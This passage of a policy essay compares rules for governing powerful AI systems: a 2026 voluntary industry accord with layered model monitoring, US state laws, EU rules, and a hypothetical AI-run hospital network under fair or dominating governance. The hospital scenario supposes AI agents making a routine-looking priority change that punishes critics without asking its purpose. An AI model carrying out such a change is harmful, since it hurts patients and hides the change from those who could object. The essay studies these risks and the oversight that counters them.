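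Aguirre wants the strictest rules for systems that combine high autonomy, broad ability and superhuman intelligence, and lighter rules for narrower tools. People would still be free to share most AI. But the most restricted systems would also give a small group the greatest advantage, so his proposal works best if nobody builds them, as he recommends.

If companies build superhuman collectives, the number of users matters less than how independent the users are of one another. When all 10,000 people with access work for one company, that company effectively holds the ability. If they work for 500 universities, courts, newspapers, hospitals and political parties in different countries, a plot by any one group would face rivals with equally good tools, and the risk of misuse would still be far lower than with 100 million users. But someone must choose the 500, and a government or company making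 that choice could leave out its critics.

### What the rules require in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

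The companies agreed to four layers of control, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. They will monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the results. There is no common auditor or standard test.

The accord mostly concerns whether models do dangerous things the company did not intend, such as breaking into other people's computers. It could make AI agents more obedient without changing who gives them orders. The board committee might restrain a reckless chief executive, which would spread control a little, but it answers to the company, not to the people the company affects.

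State laws in the United States are binding but narrower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. As signed, it did not require an outside audit. These rules make it easier to contest what a company does, because people need to know about a danger before they can object to it.

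An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and requires them to tell employees when AI plays a part in decisions such as hiring and firing. A worker who knows AI was involved has a starting point for a complaint, though the law does not guarantee that a human will make the decision.

The European Union has the strongest powers to reverse a company's decision. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, test the models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. These powers took effect in August 2026, so it is too early to say how willing the Commission will be to use them against a model that millions of people depend on.

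An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, also helps people leave and appeal. It lets them take much of their data to another provider. It also limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and in most such cases they can ask for a human to review the decision. Companies might try to avoid this by having a person approve whatever the machine suggests. The EU's highest court made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

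No law in this group gives people a share of AI income, opens membership to those who can't pay, or guarantees that a collective will keep needing their consent. Competition law and ordinary company law spread control to some extent, but legislators wrote them for organisations that depend on human staff.

### One hospital network under two sets of rules

Imagine a network of hospitals that employs 20,000 people and a much larger number of AI agents. It is the only provider of hospital care for two million people. The agents read scans, plan operations and decide who gets which treatment, and the network cures more patients than any hospital before it. It could run on either of these sets of rules, with the same staff and the same software:

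| Condition | Rules that serve patients | Rules that dominate them |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every resident can use the network | Residents can use it while their payments and behaviour satisfy the owners |
| Consent | Its licence lapses unless an elected council renews it every year | Its licence is permanent |
| Leaving | Patients can take complete records to hospitals elsewhere, and the network pays for the transfer | The network keeps the records in a format that only its own agents can read |
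| Contesting decisions | A doctor checks every refusal of treatment | A copy of the same AI model hears appeals |
| Control | Patients, staff and the council must all approve a change to the agents' instructions | Two executives can change the instructions |
| Gains | Savings pay for more treatment and lower charges | Savings go to the owners |

Suppose the agents make 10,000 treatment decisions a day and refuse treatment in 1,000 cases, 200 of them wrongly. Under the dominating rules, if patients appeal 12% of the wrong refusals, the rate in the American insurance figures, 24 cases reach the second copy of the model. It shares the first copy's blind spots, so it might correct six. Under the other rules, doctors check all 1,000 refusals, and if they catch 60% of the mistakes, they correct 120. At 15 minutes per check, this takes 250 hours a day, or about 31 doctors working eight hours each.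 The network can easily afford to employ them, but the checks only work if the doctors have time to read the cases and don't simply approve the refusals.

Suppose an executive wants to punish patients who criticise the network in public by moving them down the waiting list. Under the dominating rules, he needs the agreement of one colleague at most. If he orders the agents to do it outright, they may refuse. If he instead asks for a routine change to the software that sets priorities, Hall's results suggest that they may make it without asking what it is for. A patient sees only that her operation is now in November, and she could sue only if she found out what had happened. If she asks an AI assistant to help her get around the priority rule, it may well refuse, as the models did in Pattison and colleagues' test.

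Under the rules that serve patients, the executive would have to propose the change to people who might be on the list themselves. He might still deceive them, but a doctor who checked the delayed cases could notice that many of the patients had recently been in the newspaper.

If no executive ever wants to punish anyone, patients may be about equally healthy under both sets of rules. Those under the second set are still worse off in Pettit's sense, because their treatment depends on the goodwill of two people. Health statistics alone would not show the difference. A rival network nearby would weaken the executives' power over patients, but it might not protect every patient.

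Elected seats would not be enough either. Since 2004, England has let patients, local residents and staff elect governors for many of its public hospitals. The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust joined this system in February 2008, while its patients were suffering appalling neglect. Its governors did not stop the neglect. Relatives who campaigned outside the hospital and inspectors who investigated its unusually high death rate exposed it.
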